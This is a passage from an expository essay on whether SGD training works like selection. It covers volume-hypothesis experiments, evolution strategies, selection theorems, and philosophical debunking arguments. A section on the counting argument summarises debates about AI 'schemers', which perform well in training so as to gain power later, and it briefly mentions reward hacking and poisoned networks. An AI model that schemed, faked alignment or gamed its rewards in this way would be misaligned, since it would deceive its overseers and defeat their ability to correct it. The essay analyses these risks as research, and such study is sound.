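Some properties of random matrices make both effects plausible. Each entry in the product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many small random terms. As the width grows, the entries become almost independent, so the known entries give almost no information about the missing one. In a product of many random matrices of fixed width, one pattern tends to dominate, which makes the rows nearly proportional. In the example, depth would therefore make 6 a more likely answer. These models are much simpler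 than a language model, but they are counterexamples to the claim that random choice among fitting solutions is always as good as gradient descent.

### Measuring volume without guessing

Physicists can estimate the volume of a rare region without waiting for random draws to land in it, and they call the logarithm of that volume the region's entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) used one of their methods on a small network that learned to classify points in a spiral pattern. Among parameter settings with no training errors, the most common kind classified new points very well, and even better in deeper networks.

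Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, applied a related method to four machine learning tasks. They used molecular dynamics, which normally simulates the motion of atoms, to explore the parameter space and estimate how much of it corresponds to each combination of training loss and performance on new data. At low training loss, the most common networks generally did better on new data than the networks that SGD found. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that this advantage was larger in narrower networks and, in one example, disappeared when the network was wide enough.

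These results support the volume hypothesis, but they count against the idea that SGD samples at random from the networks that fit the training data. If it did, it would usually have reached the most common kind and matched its performance. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* suggests an explanation for networks that memorise their training data before they generalise. A liquid that cools too quickly can solidify as glass before its molecules settle into an orderly crystal. Similarly, gradient descent may lower the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in a solution that generalises badly, even though better solutions fill more of the space.

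### Binary networks with up to 600 examples

Peleg and Hein had found SGD better than random choice, whereas Yang and colleagues had found it often worse. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and Yang and colleagues used many more. Pakman and colleagues tested sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images. Some tasks used handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and others used pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), both of which have ten categories.

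To make the measurement possible, they allowed each weight only two values, −1 and 1. Their base network has 75,958 weights and therefore about 10^22,866 possible settings. They also used a version with an extra layer and another with twice as many hidden units. They wanted to count how many settings fit all the training images and how many of those reach each level of accuracy on 10,000 test images.

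No computer can check that many networks one by one, so the researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It sorts networks into groups by their training and test accuracy and wanders from one network to another by flipping a few weights at a time. Suppose one group contains a thousand times as many networks as another. An ordinary random walk would spend about a thousand times as long in the larger group. The algorithm therefore keeps a score for each group and raises it with every visit. It accepts a move with this probability:

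score of the current group / score of the new group (or 1, if the ratio is greater than 1)

Groups with high scores thus become harder to enter. When the algorithm visits both groups equally often, the larger one must have a score about a thousand times higher to offset its greater size. The scores then give the groups' relative sizes. The algorithm raises the scores by smaller and smaller factors to make this estimate more precise.

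Even with several processors sharing the work, the largest case took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per processor. Pakman and colleagues saved time by looking only at networks with at most five training errors and at a limited range of test accuracies around the most common value. They treated this value as the result of random sampling because almost all the networks that fit the training data have test accuracies close to it.

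For comparison, they trained the same networks with an adaptation of gradient descent to binary weights. They used both full batches and small ones. The results for handwritten digits were as follows:

| Training images | Network | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5% | 55.2% | 46.2% |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9% | 59.5% | 58.0% |
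| 300 | Base | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5% | 78.8% | 77.0% |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7% | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| 600 | Base | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1% | 89.0% | 87.3% |

With the base network, the advantage of full-batch gradient descent over random sampling fell from 30.2 percentage points at 30 images to 16.6 at 300 and 13.5 at 600. On pictures of clothing it fell from 27.1 to 14.4 and then 9.1. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the implicit bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the data grow, which would reconcile the earlier studies.

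The trend is less regular than the base network's results suggest. For the deeper network on digits, the gap between full-batch training and random sampling narrowed from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then widened to 12.6. The gap between SGD and random sampling widened slightly between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. Those increases were about one point or less, while accuracy commonly varied by several points between training runs, so they may be due to chance. But they make it risky to assume the trend continues beyond 600 images.

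The result also depends on how one measures the gap. With 30 digits, the base network made 1.7 times as many errors under random sampling as under full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. So the relative advantage of gradient descent grew, although the difference in percentage points shrank. That difference may have shrunk partly because there is less room for improvement at high accuracy. On pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, which fits the researchers' conclusion better.

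Random guessing among ten categories would score 10%. With 600 digits, choosing at random among versions of the base network that fit the training data scores 75%, and gradient descent adds another 13.5 points. The architecture and the training data therefore account for most of the performance in this case. Full-batch training also beat SGD for every network and every number of digits, so gradient descent's advantage over random sampling didn't come from the noise of small batches.

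The effect of width remains unclear. Under random sampling, wider networks did better in nearly all of Pakman and colleagues' experiments, about the same in Peleg and Hein's, and worse in the proofs of Alexander and colleagues. Pakman and colleagues think their disagreement with Peleg and Hein probably comes from the particular networks and datasets. They also object to treating volume as a basic explanation, because the volume of parameter settings that generalise well depends on the correct answers to new inputs, not only on the network and its training data. They regard that volume as a consequence of the bias toward simple functions.

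### What small networks can show about large ones

These experiments can disprove the claim that SGD never does more than choose at random among networks that fit the training data, because SGD beat random choice by 13 points on 16 images and gradient descent beat it by 30 points on 30 images. They also show that random choice can produce networks that perform well above chance, which an explanation based only on SGD would not predict.

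We can't infer the size of the gap in a large language model from these experiments. Such a model has billions of parameters, each of which can take far more than two values. Developers also train it on so much text that it doesn't predict every word correctly, so there is no obvious set of perfectly fitting networks to sample from. Researchers would have to choose a loss threshold instead, and the size of the gap might depend on that choice. The trend in Pakman and colleagues' experiments covers three training sets, the largest of which has only 600 images. It might continue until the gap closes, or the gap might level off.

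Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M shows that guess and check is also hopeless at this scale. But random search can start from a language model that gradient descent has already trained, instead of a random network, and look for better models with similar weights.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters in this way. An evolution strategy makes variants of a model by adding small random numbers, called perturbations, to all its parameters. It scores the answers of each variant and then updates the original model:

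new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (score above average × perturbation)

In the example with the loss (w − 3)², suppose w is 0, the perturbations are 0.1 and −0.1, and the score is minus the loss. The scores are −8.41 and −9.61, which are 0.6 above and 0.6 below average. Multiplying each perturbation by its score's difference from the average, then averaging the products, gives 0.06, so a step size of 1 moves w to 0.06. Selection followed by averaging would give the same result if 0.1 left 80% of the offspring and −0.1 left 20%. A step size of 10 moves w to 0.6, as does gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Selection followed by averaging could not produce 0.6, because it lies outside the range between the two variants.

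Unlike SGD, an evolution strategy tests actual variants of the network, but it discards all of them after each round and continues from a weighted average of them. When the perturbations are small, its update follows the gradient on average, much as the updates do in the mutating networks of Whitelam and colleagues.

Qiu and colleagues made only 30 variants per update. On a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, their method did better than PPO and GRPO, two standard methods of gradient-based reinforcement learning. They also reported more consistent results between runs and less reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend.

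Abdi and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that evolution strategies came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning with a similar amount of computation, but the models lost much more of their earlier abilities than models trained with GRPO. Evolution strategies also changed more of the parameters, and the overall size of their updates was orders of magnitude larger.

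One would expect large updates from so few variants. As with random mutations, only a tiny share of an update's length lies along the gradient, about one part in 6,000 with 30 variants and a billion parameters. The rest has little effect on the task being trained but could easily damage other abilities.

Evolution strategies save memory because they only run each variant forwards, without keeping the intermediate results that backpropagation needs from every layer. But every update requires answers from all 30 variants. Gradient-based reinforcement learning also has to generate many answers, so neither approach always uses fewer computing resources in total.

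In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) also removed the repeated updates. They made many random variants of a trained model, kept the ones that scored best, and combined their answers by voting. For large models, this was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies. The method is selection in the plainest sense, because it keeps some variants and discards the rest without changing any of them.

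Gan and Isola also found that useful variants are very rare around small models but common around large, well-trained ones. Experiments on small networks may therefore underestimate what random search can do near a large trained model. But the method depends on gradient descent having first moved the parameters to where useful variants are common.

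## What selection theorems assume about training

Some researchers hope to learn what trained systems are like without studying each training method. If every process that favours good performance produces similar systems, the difference between SGD and random search matters less. *Selection Theorems* (2021), by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, proposes a programme of mathematical work based on this hope. The results he has in mind differ considerably in what they assume about training, and some of them don't apply to SGD.

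### Wentworth's programme

A selection theorem, in Wentworth's sense, is a result about what kind of agent a process will select for in a broad class of environments. He wants to know which parts an agent has (such as goals and a world model), what passes between them, and how they relate to the brain or program that contains them. For example, animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and he suggests looking for a general theorem to explain this.

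Wentworth counts natural selection, machine learning and economic profitability as processes that select agents. Each favours systems that do well by some measure, and he hopes that a theorem about good performers will cover all three, though he doesn't argue that they work in the same way. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), a summary of his ideas by another writer, adds the examples of a researcher who scraps some AI designs and keeps others, and a market in which bad traders go bankrupt. Both examples are filters, but a gradient step is not. In a review posted under Wentworth's article, a reader called DragonGod goes further, listing SGD with natural selection, human design and Newton's method for approximating the square root of 2. Newton's method repeatedly corrects a single guess, so if it counts as selection, the word means little more than optimisation.

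This loose usage is harmless if the theorems don't rely on a stricter meaning of selection. Wentworth says that a selection theorem need not mention selection. It might describe all the best-performing systems, most of them, or those that a particular kind of pressure produces. A theorem about all good performers assumes only that the trained system performs well. A theorem about most of them also assumes that training reaches each system with roughly the probability the theorem gives it, and a theorem about the effects of competition assumes that there are competitors.

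### Results that need only good performance

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment. By a world model they mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time.
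- The agent has at least two possible actions, sees the full state, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a stuck door with probability 0.7, and the door closes again after each success. An observer who doesn't know this probability gives the robot the goal of opening the door either at most r times or more than r times in ten pushes, and the robot's first action commits it to one of these.

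| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

An ideal robot changes its choice at r = 7. From this the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, because any other value would move the change. With 100 pushes, the change comes at r = 70 and the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must still change at 7 in the ten-push version, since the worse choice there has only 62% of the best chance. With a failure rate of 0.4 it could wait until 8, which would make the observer's estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model.

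If p is the true probability of an outcome, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1, this limit is about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.007 when n is 10,001. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the limits are about 0.2 and 0.02. So an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success must still contain an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. However, the relative error can be large for rare outcomes. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needn't contain a model. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities.

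They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem establishes only that an agent's behaviour encodes the information in its model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. It assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, which hardly any real system does. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where that assumption fails.

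The theorem's assumptions and proof don't depend on how the agent came to exist. Natural selection, SGD or guess and check could have produced it, or a programmer could have written it by hand. The theorem therefore holds even if SGD is not selection, or if its results only roughly match a posterior. But applying the theorem to a particular system requires showing that the system performs well enough on the relevant goals. A low training loss doesn't show this by itself, because the goals may differ from anything in the training data.

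Other theorems about performance need an extra step before they can be used to predict anything. A trader who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and who will pay a penny for each swap to a fruit he prefers, can make three swaps and end up with the fruit he started with and three pennies fewer. He would have done better to refuse. Coherence theorems generalise this example by showing that any strategy that no other strategy beats in this way is equivalent to maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. Wentworth makes the extra step by inferring that, other things being equal, we should expect selection to favour the better strategy.

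That inference does depend on the process, because a better strategy can exist without training reaching it. But SGD and a lineage that evolves by small mutations can get stuck in the same places, so the inference would be no safer if SGD were selection.

### The counting argument for scheming

Many arguments about AI risk concern what training will probably produce, not what every good performer must be like. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers whether SGD might produce a "schemer", a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. Such a model would have to understand that it is in training, have goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it, and conclude that earning high reward now would help it, or other AI systems, achieve those goals. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained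 with standard methods, and called this a gut estimate.

The counting argument is one of his reasons for concern. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. An honest model that does well has to want gold coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole future, since any of these goals could give it a reason to collect coins until it had more power. Far more goals could therefore lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so SGD will probably select a schemer.

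The strict counting argument, as Carlsmith calls it, assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any of the models that earn high reward. Carlsmith doesn't fully accept it. He compares it to predicting where Bob will eat from the number of restaurants of each kind. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide.

Even a huge ratio of scheming goals to honest ones might not matter. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) scheming goals for each honest one. If each training step could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps would be enough to overcome that ratio, and large training runs may take more than a million. His numbers are illustrative, and he pictures SGD as a filter on a list of goals, but the point also holds for gradient descent. In the example with the loss (w − 3)² and a learning rate of 0.1, about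 311 steps shrink the distance between w and 3 by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Random guesses from the original range would need around 10³⁰ draws to get that close.

Carlsmith is more persuaded by a version he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously. He admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

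### Belrose and Pope's parody

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so a function that gets the training examples right can do almost anything on the rest. Nearly all such functions fail on new problems, so the counting argument predicts that SGD will find one that fails, but trained networks usually generalise.

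Networks can also represent the failures. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, poisoned networks, like the one in Scherlis and Belrose's study, had near-perfect training accuracy but scored less than 53% on new data in a two-way task where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks had parameters close to those it found.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. They also doubt that a trained model has a separate place for a goal, which training could fill with the goal of making paperclips or staples. In their view, a goal is a summary of how a system behaves, so there is no hidden list of goals for SGD to draw from. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously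 at perhaps 0.1% or less.

### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, defended a corrected counting argument in the discussion that followed. The parody counts each function once, whereas counting parameter settings gives simple functions far more weight and therefore predicts generalisation, as in the proofs by Buzaglo and colleagues.

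This answers the parody but leaves open whether scheming has more weight than honesty. Steven Byrnes thinks a count weighted by simplicity still favours bad goals. He argues that a specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that names helpfulness, and that a goal left to chance will probably be one nobody wanted. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the model must keep track of both the truth and its story. This would count against schemers if training favours networks that solve a task with little computation. His argument also assumes a powerful model that can already deceive and plan. He agrees that without that assumption, counting is negligible evidence.

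One participant objected that if simplicity determines the weights, the counting adds nothing. After 1,000 flips of a biased coin, 600 of them heads, almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that heads come up about 60% of the time. He also mentioned a game-playing agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. It learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, but moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed the problem. Countless strange behaviours would have fitted those levels, and the agent learned none of them. Byrnes answers that this agent was far too simple to scheme, so its success is little evidence about models that could.

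The parody is also weak because a network that overfits visibly fails on ordinary test data, whereas a schemer would do well on it if it believed that good performance would help it gain power. SGD's success at avoiding overfitting is evidence against scheming only if whatever makes networks generalise also makes schemers unlikely. Belrose and Pope think it does, partly because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues, while networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually. That is a claim about SGD's actual bias, and evidence for it would be more useful than a count.

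*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses a puzzle about the chance that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on a circle, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a random radius and draws the chord at right angles to it, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The puzzle has no definite answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord. Similarly, a count of possible goals has no definite meaning without an account of how training produces them.

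A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of choosing, unless it included a built-in preference for them. The post's author answered that most conceivable sets of DNA for a creature as intelligent as a mouse might produce something without legs, yet evolution readily produced legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but thinks this evidence becomes weaker the further the count is from how developers train models.

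### What the counting argument needs from SGD

The counting argument doesn't require variants that compete. SGD could produce schemers as often as a filter would, and developers would face the same risk. But if SGD is not a filter, the share of schemers among well-performing models doesn't automatically give the probability of getting one. A filter that guesses and checks can land on any model that fits, however isolated it is, while SGD has to get there from its starting point, usually by small steps that improve performance. In one route to scheming, SGD turns an honest model into a schemer because schemers earn more reward. Carlsmith considers it a serious objection that the first small changes towards scheming may bring no benefit. He doesn't think this rules the route out, since people once made the same argument about the evolution of eyes and were wrong.

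If SGD only approximates a posterior, the argument depends on how large the errors are. Suppose SGD never reaches any function more than K times as often as the posterior implies. Then for any group of functions,

probability under SGD ≤ K × probability under the posterior

The upper limit on how often SGD produces an honest model is K times the honest models' share of the posterior. If that share were a millionth and K were 10, SGD would produce one in at most 1 of every 100,000 runs on average. If the share were a tenth, the limit would be 100%, so it would rule nothing out. The same formula applies to reassuring results, such as a proof that bad networks are rare among those that fit the data.

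Nobody knows K for a large language model. Even in the small experiments of Mingard and colleagues, SGD and the posterior agreed closely only for the most common functions, and much less well when some training labels were random. The formula also needs the share of the posterior that belongs to schemers, which nobody has measured.

### Results that need competing populations

Some results about evolution depend on individuals affecting one another's success. John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone follows it. In their best-known example, animals compete for food. "Hawks" fight for it, while "doves" give way to hawks and share with other doves. If the food is worth 2 and an injury is worth −4, two hawks that meet each get −1 on average, since each is equally likely to win the food or be injured.

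| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

When a quarter of the animals are hawks, hawks get an average payoff of 1.25 and doves get 0.75, so hawks become more common. When three quarters are hawks, hawks average −0.25 and doves 0.25, so hawks become rarer. The population settles at half and half, with an average payoff of 0.5. Everyone would get 1 if all were doves, but then a single hawk would get 2 and leave more offspring.

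In ordinary training on a fixed dataset, a network's loss doesn't depend on what other networks do, and no rare type can invade. Suppose SGD trains one network to control all the animals and maximise their average payoff. If the network plays hawk with probability p, the average is 1 − 2p², which is highest at p = 0. Training therefore makes every animal a dove, while natural selection would make half of them hawks. The biological theorem wouldn't apply even if SGD matched a posterior perfectly, because in Bayes' rule a function's fit depends on the data, not on how common the other functions are.

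The result can reappear if the training setup recreates the conflict. Suppose the network plays against a copy of itself, and each gradient step treats the copy's behaviour as fixed. The slope of the network's own payoff is 1 − 2p, so p rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. Training leads to the same mixture as evolution, but needs no population. The result depends on success being tied to the opponent's behaviour, which developers can arrange with or without selection.

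The Kelly criterion, which Wentworth lists as an existing selection theorem, has a similar limitation. If a gambler makes repeated bets at even odds with a 60% chance of winning, betting everything each time gives the highest expected wealth, but the chance of having any money left after 20 bets is about one in 27,000. Betting 20% of one's money each time gives the fastest long-run growth, so in a market of many such gamblers, those who follow this rule will eventually own nearly all the wealth. A network that SGD trains to maximise expected profit on each bet will learn to bet everything. It will learn the 20% rule only if its developers choose a suitable loss, such as minus the logarithm of wealth.

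## Whether selection explains an individual's moral beliefs

Whether SGD counts as selection makes no difference to many predictions about a trained network, but it might matter for debunking arguments. Some philosophers hold that natural selection doesn't explain any particular person's traits, and so can't discredit any particular person's moral beliefs. If they are right, this defence works against debunking arguments that appeal to selection, but not against those that appeal to teaching or a pill.

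### The negative view

The defence generalises Sober's point about the classroom, where an entrance test explains which children are in the room but not how any of them learned to read. Philosophers of biology call the general claim the negative view, and Witteveen (2019) states it precisely in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*. According to this view, if there has been natural selection for trait T over trait T′ in a population, only inheritance and development, not that selection, can explain why any individual born in the population has T rather than T′.

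Witteveen gives the example of Rose, who prefers partners with blue eyes. Her current partner, Thom, had blue eyes before she met him and would still have them if she preferred brown. Her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why Thom does.

Anyone who asks why Thom has blue eyes rather than brown assumes that Thom exists. A good answer identifies something that could have given Thom brown eyes, not something that could have prevented his existence. Anna has opposable thumbs. If selection had strongly favoured some other kind of thumb, her parents would have died young and Anna would never have existed. If selection had favoured it only weakly, her parents would have had her anyway, and she would have inherited their opposable thumbs. In neither case would Anna have existed with the other kind of thumb.

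### Neander's reply

The philosopher Karen Neander replied in 1988 with an argument that Hanson quotes at length in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2017). Anna has opposable thumbs because her parents had them, and they had them because of their own parents, but this chain of inheritance can't go back forever. At various points, mutations or new combinations of genes changed her ancestors' thumbs, and virtually all of these changes made the thumbs more opposable. Since mutation is random, this is remarkable, and Neander thought only selection for opposable thumbs could explain it.

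Selection also affects which traits are likely to arise later. Suppose a good thumb requires mutations A and B, each of which occurs in one birth in a million, and A is slightly useful by itself. If only one parent in a million passes on A, a child with both mutations will appear about once in a trillion births. If selection has already spread A to everyone, the rate rises to about once in a million births.

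A defender of the negative view can accept all this as an explanation of why people with opposable thumbs exist. Whether it also explains why Anna has them depends on whether she could have had different ancestors. According to origin essentialism, she couldn't, because a child of other parents would be someone else. Mohan Matthen, who agrees with Neander that selection can explain an individual's traits, objects that a scientific account of selection shouldn't rely on everyday intuitions about identity.

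Witteveen thinks the critics need to do more than reject origin essentialism. They would also have to specify which other people could have been Anna's parents and show that different selection would have caused Anna herself, rather than some other child, to have those parents. He finds no theory of identity in their work that begins to do this.

Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, instead criticises the test behind the negative view. The test is whether the individual would have had the other trait if selection had favoured it. Birch applies a test of the same form to inheritance. A dark moth's parents might have lived when selection killed every pale moth before it could breed. If they had carried the gene for pale wings, they would have died before breeding and the moth would never have existed, so it would not have been pale. By this test, the parents' genes don't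 help to explain why the moth is dark, which is absurd.

Witteveen replies that the question about the moth's colour presupposes that the moth exists. The relevant case is therefore one in which pale parents survive and have this same moth, which would then be pale. So the test gives the right answer about genes, and selection still fails it.

### Selection that acts through development

Witteveen's reply relies on a narrow sense of "explain", which may account for some of the dispute. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, distinguishes explaining the whole fact that Anna has opposable thumbs from explaining only why she has those thumbs rather than different ones. Cheng considers both legitimate, but argues that the negative view is false even for the second, with counterexamples from symbiosis, gene transfer between organisms and selection among genes.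 For instance, a bacterium can pick up a gene from a neighbour during its life. If selection had made a different gene common among its neighbours, the same bacterium might have picked up that one.

The philosopher Tim Lewens described a related case, in which a trait develops normally only if a certain proportion of the surrounding population has it. Suppose a young bird learns whatever song most adults around it sing, and selection has made one song common. If selection had made another song common, the same bird would have learned that one instead. Witteveen accepts that such cases explain an individual's traits, but he classifies them as developmental explanations that happen to involve selection, so he doesn't regard them as exceptions to the negative view.

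The debate remains open, according to *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope* (McLoone 2022). But Witteveen and his critics agree that selection can help to explain an individual's traits if it affects how that individual develops, and this point matters for trained networks.

### The case against debunking

The negative view threatens evolutionary debunking because debunkers want to cast doubt on beliefs that particular people hold. Mogensen (2016), in *Do evolutionary debunking arguments rest on a mistake about evolutionary explanations?*, argues that debunkers assume Neander's side is right without defending it. Hanson, who reports this argument, thinks debunking fails even if Neander is right.

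Hanson distinguishes two meanings of the claim that natural selection has shaped our moral beliefs. On the predicative reading, selection caused each of us to hold our moral beliefs. On the quantificational reading, selection explains why the world contains many people with these beliefs and few without them. Hanson argues that debunkers' evidence supports only the quantificational reading, since it concerns which of our ancestors left more descendants. But Joyce's comparison with the Napoleon pill requires the predicative reading, because the pill changed what a particular woman believed.

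The same distinction applies to claims about what we might have believed. Darwin suggested that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Debunkers take this to show how easily we could have had terrible moral beliefs. Hanson replies that different selection would have produced different creatures, whose possible mistakes don't threaten our knowledge. If Neander's side is right, it may follow that Anna would have approved of killing brothers if selection had favoured such approval and she had still existed, but it doesn't follow that she would have existed.

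Hanson also denies that learning about selection should make us less confident in our moral beliefs. Someone who draws a card and learns that it is a heart should still give it a one in 13 chance of being an ace. Similarly, if a belief's usefulness for reproduction is unrelated to its truth, learning that the belief was useful shouldn't change the chance that it is true.

This comparison leaves out people whose confidence rests partly on evolution. One reason to trust our eyes is that animals that misjudged the distance to a cliff edge tended to die. Someone who trusted their moral sense for a similar reason would lose that reason if they learned that selection did not depend on whether moral beliefs were true.

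A debunker can also accept the negative view and argue from mutation instead. If selection doesn't explain why Anna has the tendencies behind her moral beliefs, then inheritance and development do, and what she inherited originated in mutations. Mutations are no more responsive to moral truth than selection is. Hanson could answer that random mutations also produced eyes, so an origin in mutation doesn't rule out an ability to discern moral truths. But selection made eyes common because they worked, and the debunker thinks it did nothing comparable for moral insight.

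### Ultimate and proximate causes

Andreas Mogensen made a related objection in 2015, using the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between ultimate and proximate explanations. An ultimate explanation describes the long history through which a kind of organism came to have a trait. A proximate explanation describes the development and physiology through which living individuals have it. For bird migration, the ultimate explanation is that moving with the seasons benefited the birds' ancestors, while a proximate explanation describes how a young bird learns its route and recognises when to leave.

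In *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, Levy and Levy (2016) quote Mogensen's charge that debunkers confuse ultimate and proximate explanations. Moral truth may have played no role in selection, but people alive today might still recognise moral truths by reasoning, intuition or some other method. The ultimate explanation doesn't logically exclude this proximate one.

Levy and Levy accept the logical point but argue that the history is still evidence about how people form moral beliefs now. Their example is Swainson's thrush, which breeds in the colder parts of North America and spends the winter in Central and South America. Suppose it began to migrate when the climates of North and Central America differed much less than they do now. A fixed instinct to fly south and back would then be an unlikely explanation of its behaviour, and an ability to follow differences in climate would be a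 better one. They reconstruct the debunking argument in the same way:

1. Natural selection explains why our ancestors tended to form the moral beliefs they did.
2. It would not have favoured ways of forming moral beliefs that track the truth.
3. So our ancestors' moral beliefs generally didn't track the truth.
4. We inherited our ways of forming moral beliefs from them.
5. So our own moral beliefs probably don't track the truth either.

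The word "probably" makes this version less vulnerable to Mogensen's objection, but the argument then depends on how strong the evidence is. Levy and Levy point out that evolved traits can be flexible. A fruit fly's eye normally has about 1,000 light-receptor cells, but about 1,100 if the fly develops at 15°C and about 750 at 30°C. Human moral judgement could be much more flexible than this, and in the right surroundings people might revise their judgements towards the truth. The starting assumption is also uncertain. Levy and Levy's later paper, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary accounts that Street and Joyce rely on.

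Severini's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and the Moral Niche* (2016) replies more broadly to Mogensen that ultimate and proximate causes are complementary, so the distinction between them can't affect debunking arguments. This inference seems hasty. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* also describes the two kinds of explanation as complementary, but warns that researchers have conflated them. Two explanations can complement each other without one revealing much about the other, so a debunker still needs the kind of evidence that Levy and Levy describe.

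Witteveen defends the negative view but also rejects its use against debunking. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments and the explanatory scope of natural selection* (2021), he argues that this objection rests on a mistaken view of selection explanations and how they relate to justification.

One can hold both positions, because a filter can weaken the justification for a belief without explaining why anyone holds it. Suppose a television programme invites a woman who has correctly predicted, ten years in a row, whether the stock market would rise or fall. She considers her record proof of skill, but then learns that the producers followed a thousand forecasters and invited the only one with a perfect record. If all thousand had guessed at random, with an even chance of being right each year, about one would have had a perfect record. The producers' choice doesn't explain any of her predictions,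 but learning about it removes much of her reason to think she is skilled. Facts about how a group came to have its members can therefore affect what one member is justified in believing, though Hanson doubts this in the moral case.

### Training as part of a network's development

None of these philosophers applies the arguments to neural networks, so extending them to training requires further steps. The negative view contrasts selection with inheritance and development, and SGD belongs with development because it alters the same network that later holds the values.

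Developers could take two copies of a language model already trained on a large amount of text, then train one on ratings that favour condemning cruelty and the other on ratings that favour praising it. The same model could thus have had different values through different training, whereas the negative view holds that Anna couldn't have had different thumbs through different selection.

If SGD is transformational change, the negative view therefore offers no defence of trained values. Hanson's distinction doesn't help either, because the predicative reading is true of the network. Training caused this model to condemn cruelty, as the pill caused one woman's belief. Darwin's bees also become more relevant, because the same model that now has good values would have had terrible ones with different training. The debunker must still show that training had nothing to do with moral truth, but no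 longer has to show that the cause acted on an individual.

Human upbringing is a closer comparison than human evolution. Someone who says "you only believe that because your parents taught you" is making a claim about what happened to a particular child. One can dispute the claim or answer that the parents taught the truth, but the negative view does not rebut it. Street includes upbringing and culture among the causes of her own judgements, so part of her case against human values does not depend on the dispute about selection either.

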